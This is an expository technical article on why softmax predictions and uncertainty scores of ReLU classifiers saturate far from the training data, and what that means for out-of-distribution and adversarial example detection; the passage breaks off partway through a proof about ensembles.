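# Vanishing gradients in ReLU networks and their effect on uncertainty estimation and adversarial example detection

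## ReLU networks, uncertainty scores and the two kinds of gradient

A neural network classifier maps an input, such as an image or a row of patient measurements, to a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It does this for any input of the right size, so a classifier of handwritten digits will assign a photograph of a shoe to one of its ten digit classes, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers have tried to detect inputs unlike the training data by using scores that measure the network's uncertainty, or by using its gradients, the derivatives that describe how an output or a loss responds to a small change.

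In a large and common family of networks, the gradients of the prediction usually shrink towards zero far from the training data, and the uncertainty scores settle at a fixed level. Explaining when this happens and what problems it causes requires a few definitions.

### From input to probabilities

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden units output max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit either passes t on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is an affine function Vx + a of its input x, with a fixed matrix V and vector a. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives V and a layer by layer. It also describes the set of inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive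 units as a convex polytope, the intersection of one half-space per hidden unit. These polytopes, called the network's linear regions, are finite in number and cover the input space, and some extend to infinity. The same description applies to networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling.

The last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit $f_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the C logits into probabilities that add up to one:

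$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

A toy network has two input features, two hidden units and two classes. The hidden units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and the logits are $f_1 = 1.5h_1 - h_2$ and $f_2 = 0.5h_1 + h_2$. At the input (1, 2), the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so the logits are 3 and 1. The softmax gives e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 for the first class and 0.12 for the second. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 103 and 101 would produce the same ones.

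Wherever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_2 > x_1$, the first unit is active and the second is not. On that linear region the logits are $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 1.5$ and $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5$. The region is unbounded and includes, for example, the input (100, 200), so the same formulas apply there even if nothing in the training set resembles that input.

### Four uncertainty scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the class probabilities. A low value signals uncertainty, and computing the score requires only one network. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline detector.

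The other scores are most useful with several predictions for the same input. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and in the Bayesian view a prediction should average over all of them. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with the mean $\bar p$ of K predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(K)}$. The definitions below use $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ for the entropy of a distribution. The example numbers are for two models that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), compared with two models that both output (0.55, 0.45).

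| Score | Formula | The two models disagree | The two models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_c \bar p_c$ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Class variance | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p^{(k)}_c - \bar p_c)^2$ | 0.1225 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy | $H(\bar p)$ | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p^{(k)})$ | 0.275 | 0 |

The mean prediction is (0.55, 0.45) in both cases, which determines the first and third rows. For the disagreeing pair, each model's probability for a given class lies 0.35 from the mean, so the variance is 0.35² = 0.1225. The two models have entropies of 0.325 and 0.500 (with natural logarithms), which average 0.413. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the mean prediction, 0.688, gives a mutual information of 0.275.

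So maximum probability and predictive entropy do not distinguish the two pairs, but class variance and mutual information do. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains why this difference might matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, the best possible forecast for a fair coin stays at 50–50 however many flips are in the training set. Predictive entropy includes both kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much one would learn about the weights from the input's true label, so it is meant to isolate the epistemic part. An ambiguous digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should have high entropy and low mutual information.

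Class variance has a less principled origin, but Smith and Gal find that it is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the example, that term is 0.245 (twice the class variance), and the exact mutual information is 0.275. Mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, because it equals that entropy minus an average of entropies, which are never negative. So whenever the averaged prediction is close to certain, the mutual information is also low, whatever the reason for the certainty.

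Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class and highest for a uniform distribution, where it equals log C for C classes, or 0.693 for two. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020), whose theorem on ReLU classifiers is central to this subject, states the reverse in a passing remark, but its formulas are correct and do not depend on that remark.

A single fixed network has a class variance and a mutual information of zero at every input, because it gives only one prediction for each. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two common ways to obtain several predictions. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at test time, so that each pass uses a slightly different network, and average the results of many passes on the same input. They derive this procedure as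 approximate inference in a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process, and it needs no retraining if the network already has dropout. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train separate networks, five by default, and average their probabilities. Each network is trained on the full training set from different random starting weights. When they gave each network its own random resample of the data, performance got worse. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that Monte Carlo dropout is 40 times slower than the plain softmax baseline. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training as well as for prediction.

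### The input gradient and the parameter gradient

"The gradient" of a network can mean two different things, and claims about one often fail for the other.

The input gradient is the derivative of an output or a score with respect to the input features, with the weights held fixed. It measures how much a small change to the input would alter the prediction. In the toy network at (1, 2), the derivative of the first class's probability with respect to $x_1$ is $p_1 p_2 (1.5 - 0.5)$, or about 0.105, so increasing that feature by 0.1 adds roughly one percentage point to the probability. Attackers use input gradients to find damaging changes to an image. Ulmer and Cinà use them as a diagnostic by plotting the size of an uncertainty score's gradient across the input space. Where the gradient is close to zero, moving the input further hardly changes the score.

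The parameter gradient is the derivative of a loss with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed. It sets the direction of each update during training, and it can also serve as an uncertainty score at test time. A loss normally needs a correct label, which a new input does not have. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, therefore use a loss that measures how far the softmax output is from the uniform distribution, which amounts to averaging the usual training loss over every possible label. They use the norm of the resulting gradient as the score, hypothesizing that familiar inputs produce larger gradients than unfamiliar ones.

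In the toy network, the derivative of that loss with respect to the weight from the first hidden unit to the first logit is $(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})h_1$, which is about 0.76 at (1, 2). The input gradient is $p_1 p_2$, which goes to zero as the first class's probability approaches one, while the factor $p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the weight derivative goes to one half. Proving that the input gradient vanishes therefore doesn't prove that the parameter gradient vanishes too.

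### Inputs far from the data and inputs close to it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those drawn from the training distribution. Huang and colleagues consider images whose true class is not among the classes the network can choose from. Ulmer and Cinà study covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the feature values, and give the example of a hospital whose patient population or protocols change after a model has gone into use. They simulate such a shift by multiplying a feature by increasingly large factors. A rough real-world example would be a laboratory value that is a thousand times too large because someone entered it in the wrong unit.

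OOD inputs can lie near the training data or far from it. Salehi and colleagues distinguish the two cases. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their near case is CIFAR-100, a very similar set with a hundred classes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network misclassifies it. It starts from a real input and stays close to it. The standard recipe comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and is known as the fast gradient sign method. For a loss J, an input x with label y and a small number ε, the attacker computes

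$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each feature moves by at most ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An image has many thousands of features, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the logits. In one of the paper's tests, a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of such examples with an average confidence of 97.6%.

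Inputs far from the training data and adversarial examples can both produce confident wrong answers. Hein and colleagues call adversarial samples "related but different", and much of the argument about vanishing gradients depends on that difference. A theorem about what happens as an input moves towards infinity does not by itself apply to an input that differs from a real photograph by a few brightness levels. The input gradient must be usable there, because the attacker used it to build the example.

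The two problems are related. Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images, though close to real ones in pixel values, lie off the thin surface that natural images occupy within the space of all possible images. If so, adversarial images would be unfamiliar in a way that a good uncertainty score might detect, and in their tests mutual information worked better for this than entropy. They also point to "fooling images", meaningless pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. Someone may construct these on purpose, but they are far from all training data by any reasonable measure, so they count as OOD inputs here.

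### How researchers grade a detector

A detector of unusual inputs consists of a score and a threshold. Two performance measures recur, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among those commonly used for images.

The first is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds. The area is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three familiar inputs have maximum softmax probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two OOD inputs have 0.90 and 0.50. With familiar inputs as the positives, four of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, as does a score that is the same for every input, because ties count as half.

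The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are badly off. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and found an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for separating the noise from real digits was still 0.90, because the real digits mostly received even higher confidence. (Their network used GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU.) High confidence on strange inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that a network fails to rank them below normal ones.

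The second figure is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, often written FPR95. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better, and the FPR95 can be poor even when the AUROC looks respectable. In tests by Huang and colleagues on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.79 and an FPR95 of 77%. The number of classes seems to matter a lot. Salehi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the same baseline's FPR95 rose from about 17% with 50 ImageNet classes to about 77% with 1,000.

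Neither figure reflects how rare out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs raises about 50 false alarms for each OOD input, even if the detector catches every OOD input.

Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. OOD studies usually choose the familiar inputs, whereas Smith and Gal choose the adversarial examples and use uncertainty as the score. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the FPR95. With either choice, an AUROC well below 0.5 means the score is informative but ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

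## Why the gradient of a softmax prediction vanishes far from the data

Along any straight path away from the data, the logits of a ReLU network eventually change at constant rates, so the gaps between them usually grow without limit. As the gaps grow, the softmax probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially fast, and their gradients approach zero. The derivation uses only matrix multiplication and the derivative of the softmax, but its conditions are easier to get wrong, and one published version omits a necessary one.

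### The network as one affine function per region

A ReLU in effect multiplies a unit's weighted sum by 1 or 0. For a given input x, let $\Phi_l(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of hidden layer l whose weighted sum is positive and a 0 for every other unit. With these activation matrices in place of the ReLUs, a network with two hidden layers becomes

$$f(x) = W_3\,\Phi_2(x)\big(W_2\,\Phi_1(x)(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

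where the W's are the weight matrices and the b's are the constants added in each layer. Multiplying out the brackets gives $f(x) = V(x)\,x + a(x)$, with

$$V(x) = W_3\Phi_2 W_2\Phi_1 W_1, \qquad a(x) = W_3\Phi_2 W_2\Phi_1 b_1 + W_3\Phi_2 b_2 + b_3$$

Ulmer and Cinà write out the product for any number of layers, following Hein and colleagues. Each extra layer adds one weight matrix and one activation matrix.

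V has one row per class and one column per input feature. Its entry $v_{cd}$ is the derivative of logit c with respect to feature d, so the row $v_c$ is the input gradient of logit c. V and a depend on x only through the activation matrices, so both are fixed within a linear region.

In the toy network from earlier, only the first hidden unit is active at (1, 2), so

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & -1\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 1.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

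### Why a straight path ends in one region

A path that starts at a point $x_0$ and moves in a fixed direction, given by the unit vector $u$, reaches $x_0 + su$ after a distance $s$. Multiplying a whole input by a growing factor moves it straight away from the origin, while multiplying a single feature moves it parallel to a coordinate axis.

A network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so it has finitely many linear regions. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) points out that some of these regions must therefore extend to infinity. The regions are also convex, so a straight path cannot leave one and later return, because the segment between the two visits would lie inside the region. The path therefore visits each region at most once, and since there are finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.

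Hein and colleagues prove this for rays from the origin (their Lemma 3.1), and Ulmer and Cinà adapt the proof to the scaling of one feature. The argument requires regions to be defined by their on-off patterns. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) point out in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that neighbouring regions with different patterns can have the same coefficients. Merging such regions may produce a shape that isn't convex.

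In the toy network, multiplying (1, 2) by α makes the two weighted sums $3\alpha - 1$ and $-\alpha$. The first unit switches on at α = 1/3 and the second never does, so the path crosses one boundary and then stays in the same linear region.

Once the path is in its last region, V and a are fixed. The gap between the logits of classes i and j is then

$$f_i - f_j = \langle v_i - v_j,\, u\rangle\, s + \text{constant}$$

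The inner product $\langle v_c, u\rangle$ is the slope of logit c per unit of distance along the path. The gap between two logits grows linearly whenever their slopes differ. For the scaled input (α, 2α), the gap is $3\alpha - 1$, so the margin in favor of the first class increases with α.

Scaling only the first feature changes the predicted class. On the path (α, 2), the second unit switches on at α = 2, and from there the gap $f_1 - f_2$ is $5 - \alpha$, which reaches zero at α = 5 and keeps falling. The network gives the first class a probability of 0.88 at (1, 2), but the probability of the second class approaches 1 as $x_1$ grows. Far along the path, the predicted class is the one whose logit has the largest slope in the last linear region, and there may be no training data near that region.

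The argument so far does not depend on the softmax. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks in general converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. A regression network with no softmax at the end would therefore keep a constant gradient far from the data. Its output might be badly wrong there, but it would still change with the input.

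### How the softmax removes the gradient

The derivative of one class's probability with respect to any logit is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial f_{c'}} = p_c\big(\mathbb{1}[c = c'] - p_{c'}\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c = c']$ is 1 if the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise. A class's response to its own logit is $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is at most one quarter and tends to zero at either extreme. Its response to another class's logit is $-p_c p_{c'}$.

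Combining this with the chain rule gives the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x p_c = \sum_{c'} p_c\big(\mathbb{1}[c=c'] - p_{c'}\big)\,v_{c'} = p_c\sum_{c'} p_{c'}\,(v_c - v_{c'})$$

Each nonzero term in the last sum contains the probabilities of two different classes. Suppose one class, k, has a larger slope along the path than every other class. At least one class in each pair is then not k, and the probability of any such class j is at most $e^{-(f_k - f_j)}$. Let δ be the difference between the largest and the second-largest slope, and let R be the greatest distance between any two rows of V. For C classes and a large enough s,

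$$\|\nabla_x p_c\| \le (C-1)\,R\,e^{-(\delta s + g)}$$

with a constant g that depends on the starting point and the region. The gradient decays exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the lead of the steepest logit over the next steepest.

Ulmer and Cinà show in a separate lemma that the softmax saturates faster than the gradients of the logits can grow. Inside a single linear region, those gradients are rows of the fixed matrix V, so they don't grow.

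### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has one input feature x and two classes with logits 2x and 0, so the difference between the logits is z = 2x. The first class has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and its derivative with respect to x is $2p(1-p)$. The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is $\log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$, so the derivative of the entropy with respect to x is −z times the derivative of p.

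| x | Gap z | 1 − p | Probability gradient | Entropy | Size of entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Moving from x = 1 to x = 10 shrinks the probability gradient by a factor of about 50 million. The entropy gradient decays a little more slowly because it has an extra factor of z, but this factor grows only linearly and barely offsets the exponential decay.

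In practice, the computed gradient can reach exactly zero, while the formula only approaches it. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, $1 + e^{-z}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-z}$ falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which happens when z is above roughly 16.6 (x = 8.3 in the example). From there on, the computed probability is 1 and the computed value of $p(1-p)$ is exactly zero. The probability of the losing class stays nonzero for much larger z, because floating-point numbers are spaced far more finely near zero than near one. Software that works with this smaller probability, or with logarithms of probabilities, therefore retains information that is lost when computing 1 − p.

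### Scaling the whole input, one feature or several

Hein and colleagues prove the best-known version of the result, their Theorem 3.1, for the whole input x multiplied by a factor α. They assume that V has no two identical rows in any linear region. Then, for almost any x, the probability of one class, and therefore the network's confidence, tends to 1 as α grows.

"Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope. For two distinct rows $v_i$ and $v_j$, a tie requires $\langle v_i - v_j, x\rangle = 0$, which defines a hyperplane through the origin. A finite number of hyperplanes has no volume, so a randomly chosen input will practically never lie on one.

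Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have identical rows unless its output is constant. The toy network's output is constant in the region where $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ and $x_1 < x_2$. Both hidden units are off there, so V is all zeros and both classes get a probability of 0.5. The region covers as much as a quarter of all directions in the plane because the network has only two hidden units. Within it, the input gradient is exactly zero and the uncertainty is at its maximum, so a vanishing gradient doesn't always mean high confidence.

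Dividing all logits by a temperature T before the softmax, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't change the limit. It divides δ by T, so the input has to be further from the data to get equally close to that limit. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor an option to reject uncertain inputs can detect these cases. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose predictions become nearly uniform far from the data.

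The derivation shows how much an input must be scaled to reach a given confidence, which the theorem does not specify. For two classes, a confidence of 99.9% requires a logit gap of about 6.9. On the toy path (α, 2α), where the gap is $3\alpha - 1$, that takes an α of about 2.6. For trained image classifiers, Hein and colleagues scaled images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range. Still, "far away" can mean less than ten times the original input, and the factor varies a lot between networks.

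Scaling everything at once is an odd model of how data changes, since an error like the laboratory value in the wrong unit affects a single feature. Ulmer and Cinà scale one feature d and leave the others alone, and they state two results about the region in which the path ends:

- Proposition 1: if V has no zero entries, the input gradient of every class probability tends to zero.
- Proposition 2: if, in addition, column d of V has no duplicate entries, the probability of one class tends to 1.

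Both results also require the feature to start at a nonzero value, since multiplying zero by a large factor leaves the input unchanged. This is a small omission, but it can matter because many practitioners standardise their features so that the average patient has a value of zero.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, cover the case in which some features grow and others stay fixed. They predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a date, and for long-term predictions only the date moves far beyond the training data. They argue that the fixed features contribute a constant amount to each unit in the first layer, so one can add that amount to the unit's bias and drop those features from the input. Theorem 3.1 then applies to the smaller ReLU network that remains, because its whole input grows. They report that the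 limiting behaviour already appears at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the patient's recorded history.

### A counterexample to the condition on zero entries

The condition in Proposition 1 turns out to be the wrong one. Neither paper contains the following network, which is an independent check that a reader can repeat by hand. Let the hidden units be $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and let the logits be

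$$f_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad f_2 = h_1 + 2h_2$$

Where both features are positive, V has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient doesn't vanish as $x_1$ grows, even though V has no zero entries and Proposition 1 should apply. Increasing $x_1$ raises both logits equally, so the gap $f_2 - f_1$ is always $x_2$. The first class has probability $p_1 = 1/(1 + e^{x_2})$, and its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-p_1 p_2$. At $x_2 = 1$, this derivative is −0.197 however large $x_1$ becomes.

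The published proof goes wrong in Lemma 9, where Ulmer and Cinà argue that the derivative of the softmax tends to zero when a logit tends to plus or minus infinity, because that logit's exponential dominates the sum in the denominator. This is correct if one logit diverges while the others stay fixed. In the proposition, however, the absence of zero entries makes all the logits diverge together. If two logits rise at the same rate, the ratio of their exponentials stays constant, so neither comes to dominate.

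Ulmer and Cinà nearly identify the problem in a footnote, where they observe that if all the entries in a column of V are equal, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the corresponding feature is zero. They don't discuss what this means for the other features, whose gradients need not shrink.

The argument requires a unique largest slope along the path. The extra condition in Proposition 2 guarantees this, so the proposition's conclusion is correct, and the gradient vanishes under the same assumptions. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the gradient can still vanish when losing classes tie or when V has zero entries. For example, with the same hidden units and logits $f_1 = h_1$ and $f_2 = h_2$, V is the identity matrix, so half its entries are zero. The gap between the logits is $x_1 - x_2$, and at $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 1$ the gradient is only about 10⁻⁴.

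If several classes tie for the largest slope, their probabilities tend to fixed positive values $q_c$ that add up to one. The gradient of each tied class's probability then tends to $q_c\big(v_c - \sum_j q_j v_j\big)$, where the sum is over the tied classes. These limits are all zero only if the tied classes have identical rows in V, as in the region of the toy network where every unit is off.

The same issue affects the corollary by Hoffmann and Klein. They carry over the condition that V has no identical rows, but their smaller network keeps only the columns for the growing features, and the rows must differ in those columns. In the counterexample, the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) differ only in their second entries. That network doesn't quite meet the corollary's assumptions, because it has identical rows in some other regions. Adding a third hidden unit, $\max(0, -x_2)$, with weights of −1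 and −2 to the two logits fixes that. The rows then differ in every region, the gap between the logits is $x_2$ everywhere, and the prediction still doesn't depend on $x_1$.

| Result | What grows | Stated condition on V | Conclusion | Correct as stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 | Whole input | No identical rows in any region | One probability tends to 1 for almost any input | Yes |
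| Ulmer and Cinà, Proposition 1 | One feature | No zero entries | All probability gradients tend to 0 | No, it needs a unique largest slope |
| Ulmer and Cinà, Proposition 2 | One feature | No zero entries, no duplicates in the feature's column | One probability tends to 1 | Yes, if the feature isn't zero |
| Hoffmann and Klein, Corollary 1 | Some features | No identical rows in any region | One probability tends to 1 for almost any input | No, the rows must differ in the growing columns |

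This problem does not arise in Theorem 3.1 because the direction of travel is that of the input itself, and a random input does not point in one of the few directions in which slopes tie. Scaling one feature fixes the direction in advance. If the network has a tie in that direction, the tie applies to every input whose path ends in the affected region.

### Decision boundaries that run to infinity

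Two classes have equal logits on the decision boundary between them. If that boundary extends to infinity in a straight line, the two logits must have the same slope along it. The gap between the logits then stays constant along a path parallel to the boundary, so the prediction never saturates.

If we add 1 to the first logit of the counterexample, the boundary becomes the line $x_2 = 1$. Everywhere on this line, no matter how far out, both probabilities are 0.5 and the gradient has size 0.25.

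Ulmer and Cinà saw such ridges in a network with three hidden layers of 25 units, trained on 500 points that form two interlocking half-moons. When they plotted the size of the uncertainty gradient across the plane, it approached zero in large open areas but stayed high along the decision boundaries. They correctly explain that a path parallel to an axis eventually leaves such a ridge unless the ridge is parallel to that axis too. They add that a parallel boundary would produce zero entries in V, but in a network with one logit per class it produces equal entries.

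Their version does hold for a two-class network with a single output followed by a sigmoid. This is equivalent to fixing the second logit at zero, so a slope of zero in the first logit is a tie. They report in a footnote that about 6.3% of the points plotted in one of their figures had a V with at least one zero entry. For a network with one logit per class, this percentage doesn't estimate how often the gradient fails to vanish, because a zero entry is not the same as a tie.

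Trained weights can take any real value, so exact ties should be rare, and the error in Proposition 1 probably matters little for the claim that gradients usually vanish. Near-ties are more relevant in practice. If $h_1$ has a weight of 1.01 instead of 1 in the second logit of the original counterexample, the gap becomes $x_2 + 0.01x_1$. The theorem's conclusion now holds, but at $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 100$ the derivative with respect to $x_2$ still has magnitude 0.105. At $x_1 = 1{,}000$ it is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Such a network can remain uncertain, and responsive to its other features, at values of $x_1$ far beyond its training data.

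### From a vanishing gradient to a fixed score

A vanishing gradient alone doesn't prove that uncertainty scores converge to fixed values, although Ulmer and Cinà draw that conclusion from their gradient results. The derivative of $\log s$ is $1/s$, which tends to zero as $s$ grows, but $\log s$ increases without bound. A bounded score can also fail to converge. The function $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sin(\log s)$ stays between 0 and 1 and its gradient vanishes, but it keeps oscillating between those two values, more and more slowly.

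The exponential rate closes this gap. The change in a score between two points on a path is the integral of its slope between them. If the slope is never larger than $Ae^{-\delta s}$ for some constant A, the total change that remains after a distance $s_0$ is at most

$$\int_{s_0}^{\infty} A e^{-\delta s}\,ds = \frac{A}{\delta}\,e^{-\delta s_0}$$

This is finite and shrinks to zero, so the score converges. In the worked example, the probability changes by at most 0.00005 between x = 5 and infinity.

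The rate also matters for the entropy, whose gradient is $-\sum_c (1 + \log p_c)\,\nabla_x p_c$, because the logarithm of a losing class's probability tends to minus infinity. The product still vanishes, since the magnitude of $\log p_c$ grows only linearly with distance while $\nabla_x p_c$ decays exponentially. Ulmer and Cinà treat the bracket as a scalar multiplied by something that tends to zero, which doesn't guarantee that the product vanishes if the scalar grows without bound. If the largest slope is unique, the maximum softmax probability of a single network converges to 1 and its entropy to 0. For an average over several models, the same bound applies to each model.

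### Scores that do not saturate

The logits themselves never stop changing, so a score computed from them directly might seem to avoid the problem. The most popular one is the energy score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes it as a replacement for the maximum softmax probability:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

Here T is again a temperature, usually 1, and a low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input. The negative energy is a smooth version of the largest logit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that −E exceeds the largest logit by at most T log C.

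For T = 1, the gradient of −E is $\sum_c p_c v_c$, the average of the rows of V weighted by the class probabilities. Once class k has all the probability, this average is $v_k$, a constant. In the worked example with logits 2x and 0, the negative energy is 2.1 at x = 1, 10.0 at x = 5 and 20.0 at x = 10. Its slope is 1.76 at x = 1 and almost exactly 2 at x = 5 and x = 10, where the probability barely changes with x.

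At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Far from the data, one of these terms tends to minus infinity and the other to plus infinity. They cancel almost perfectly, which discards the overall size of the logits.

That size can be informative for ordinary images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* compares a familiar image with one from SVHN, a dataset on which the network had not trained. Their softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two CIFAR-100 images, an easy one and one whose correct class the network ranked only 27th. The confidences are 1.0 and 0.998, while the negative energies are 32.49 and 14.08. The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations,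 so they show that energy can differ clearly when confidence barely does, but not how often this happens.

None of these images is far from the data in the sense of the theorems. Far from the data, the energy is approximately the negative of the largest logit, so if that logit has a positive slope, the energy falls without limit. A detector that classifies low-energy inputs as familiar then ranks the most distant inputs as the most familiar. In the toy network, the energy is about -3.1 at (1, 2) and about -448 at (100, 200). If every logit has a negative slope, the energy rises instead and the detector works as intended. With many classes, it seems more likely that at least one slope is positive.

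Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves that a constant added to every logit, which cancels in the softmax, shifts the negative energy by the same amount. The shift can vary from one input to the next. In the counterexample, $h_1$ adds $x_1$ to both logits. The probabilities don't depend on $x_1$, but the energy drops by 1 for each unit that $x_1$ rises. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for this network as for one without $h_1$.

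Recent detectors still build on the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) combines it with other signals. Some classes have systematically higher logits than others on familiar data, so *TriScore* first corrects this bias by subtracting a fixed average from each logit. This may well help near the data, but subtracting a constant doesn't change a logit's slope, so the energy behaves the same way far from the data.

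Still, the energy retains information about distance that the softmax discards. A detector with a second threshold could flag energies far below any that occurred on familiar data, and Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule this out because it concerns only the probabilities. Such a detector would flag the toy input (100, 200), but it might miss inputs in regions where the logits barely change, such as the quarter of the toy network's plane where both hidden units are off and the energy is constant.

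## What happens to ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout help only in part with inputs far from the data. Training pushes the networks' predictions to agree where there are examples, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere, so disagreement could serve as a warning. However, each network's predictions saturate far from the data, so their average stops changing too.

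### Theorem 1 and its proof

Ulmer and Cinà consider K ReLU networks, which can be ensemble members, dropout passes or samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior (an estimated probability distribution over the weights). Dropout passes are included because a ReLU network with some units set to zero is still a ReLU network. Each network divides the input space differently, so scaling one feature d moves the input into K different unbounded regions, one per network, each with its own matrix $V^{(k)}$. According to their Theorem 1, if none of these matrices has a zero entry, the maximum softmax probability, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows.

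The counterexample from the previous section applies here too, so the condition needs the same correction. The gradients of all four scores vanish if, in each network's last region, one logit has a larger slope along the path than all the others. The class with the largest slope can differ between networks.

The proof starts with the mean prediction:

$$\|\nabla_x \bar p_c\| = \Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \nabla_x p_c^{(k)}\Big\| \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big\|\nabla_x p_c^{(k)}\big\|$$

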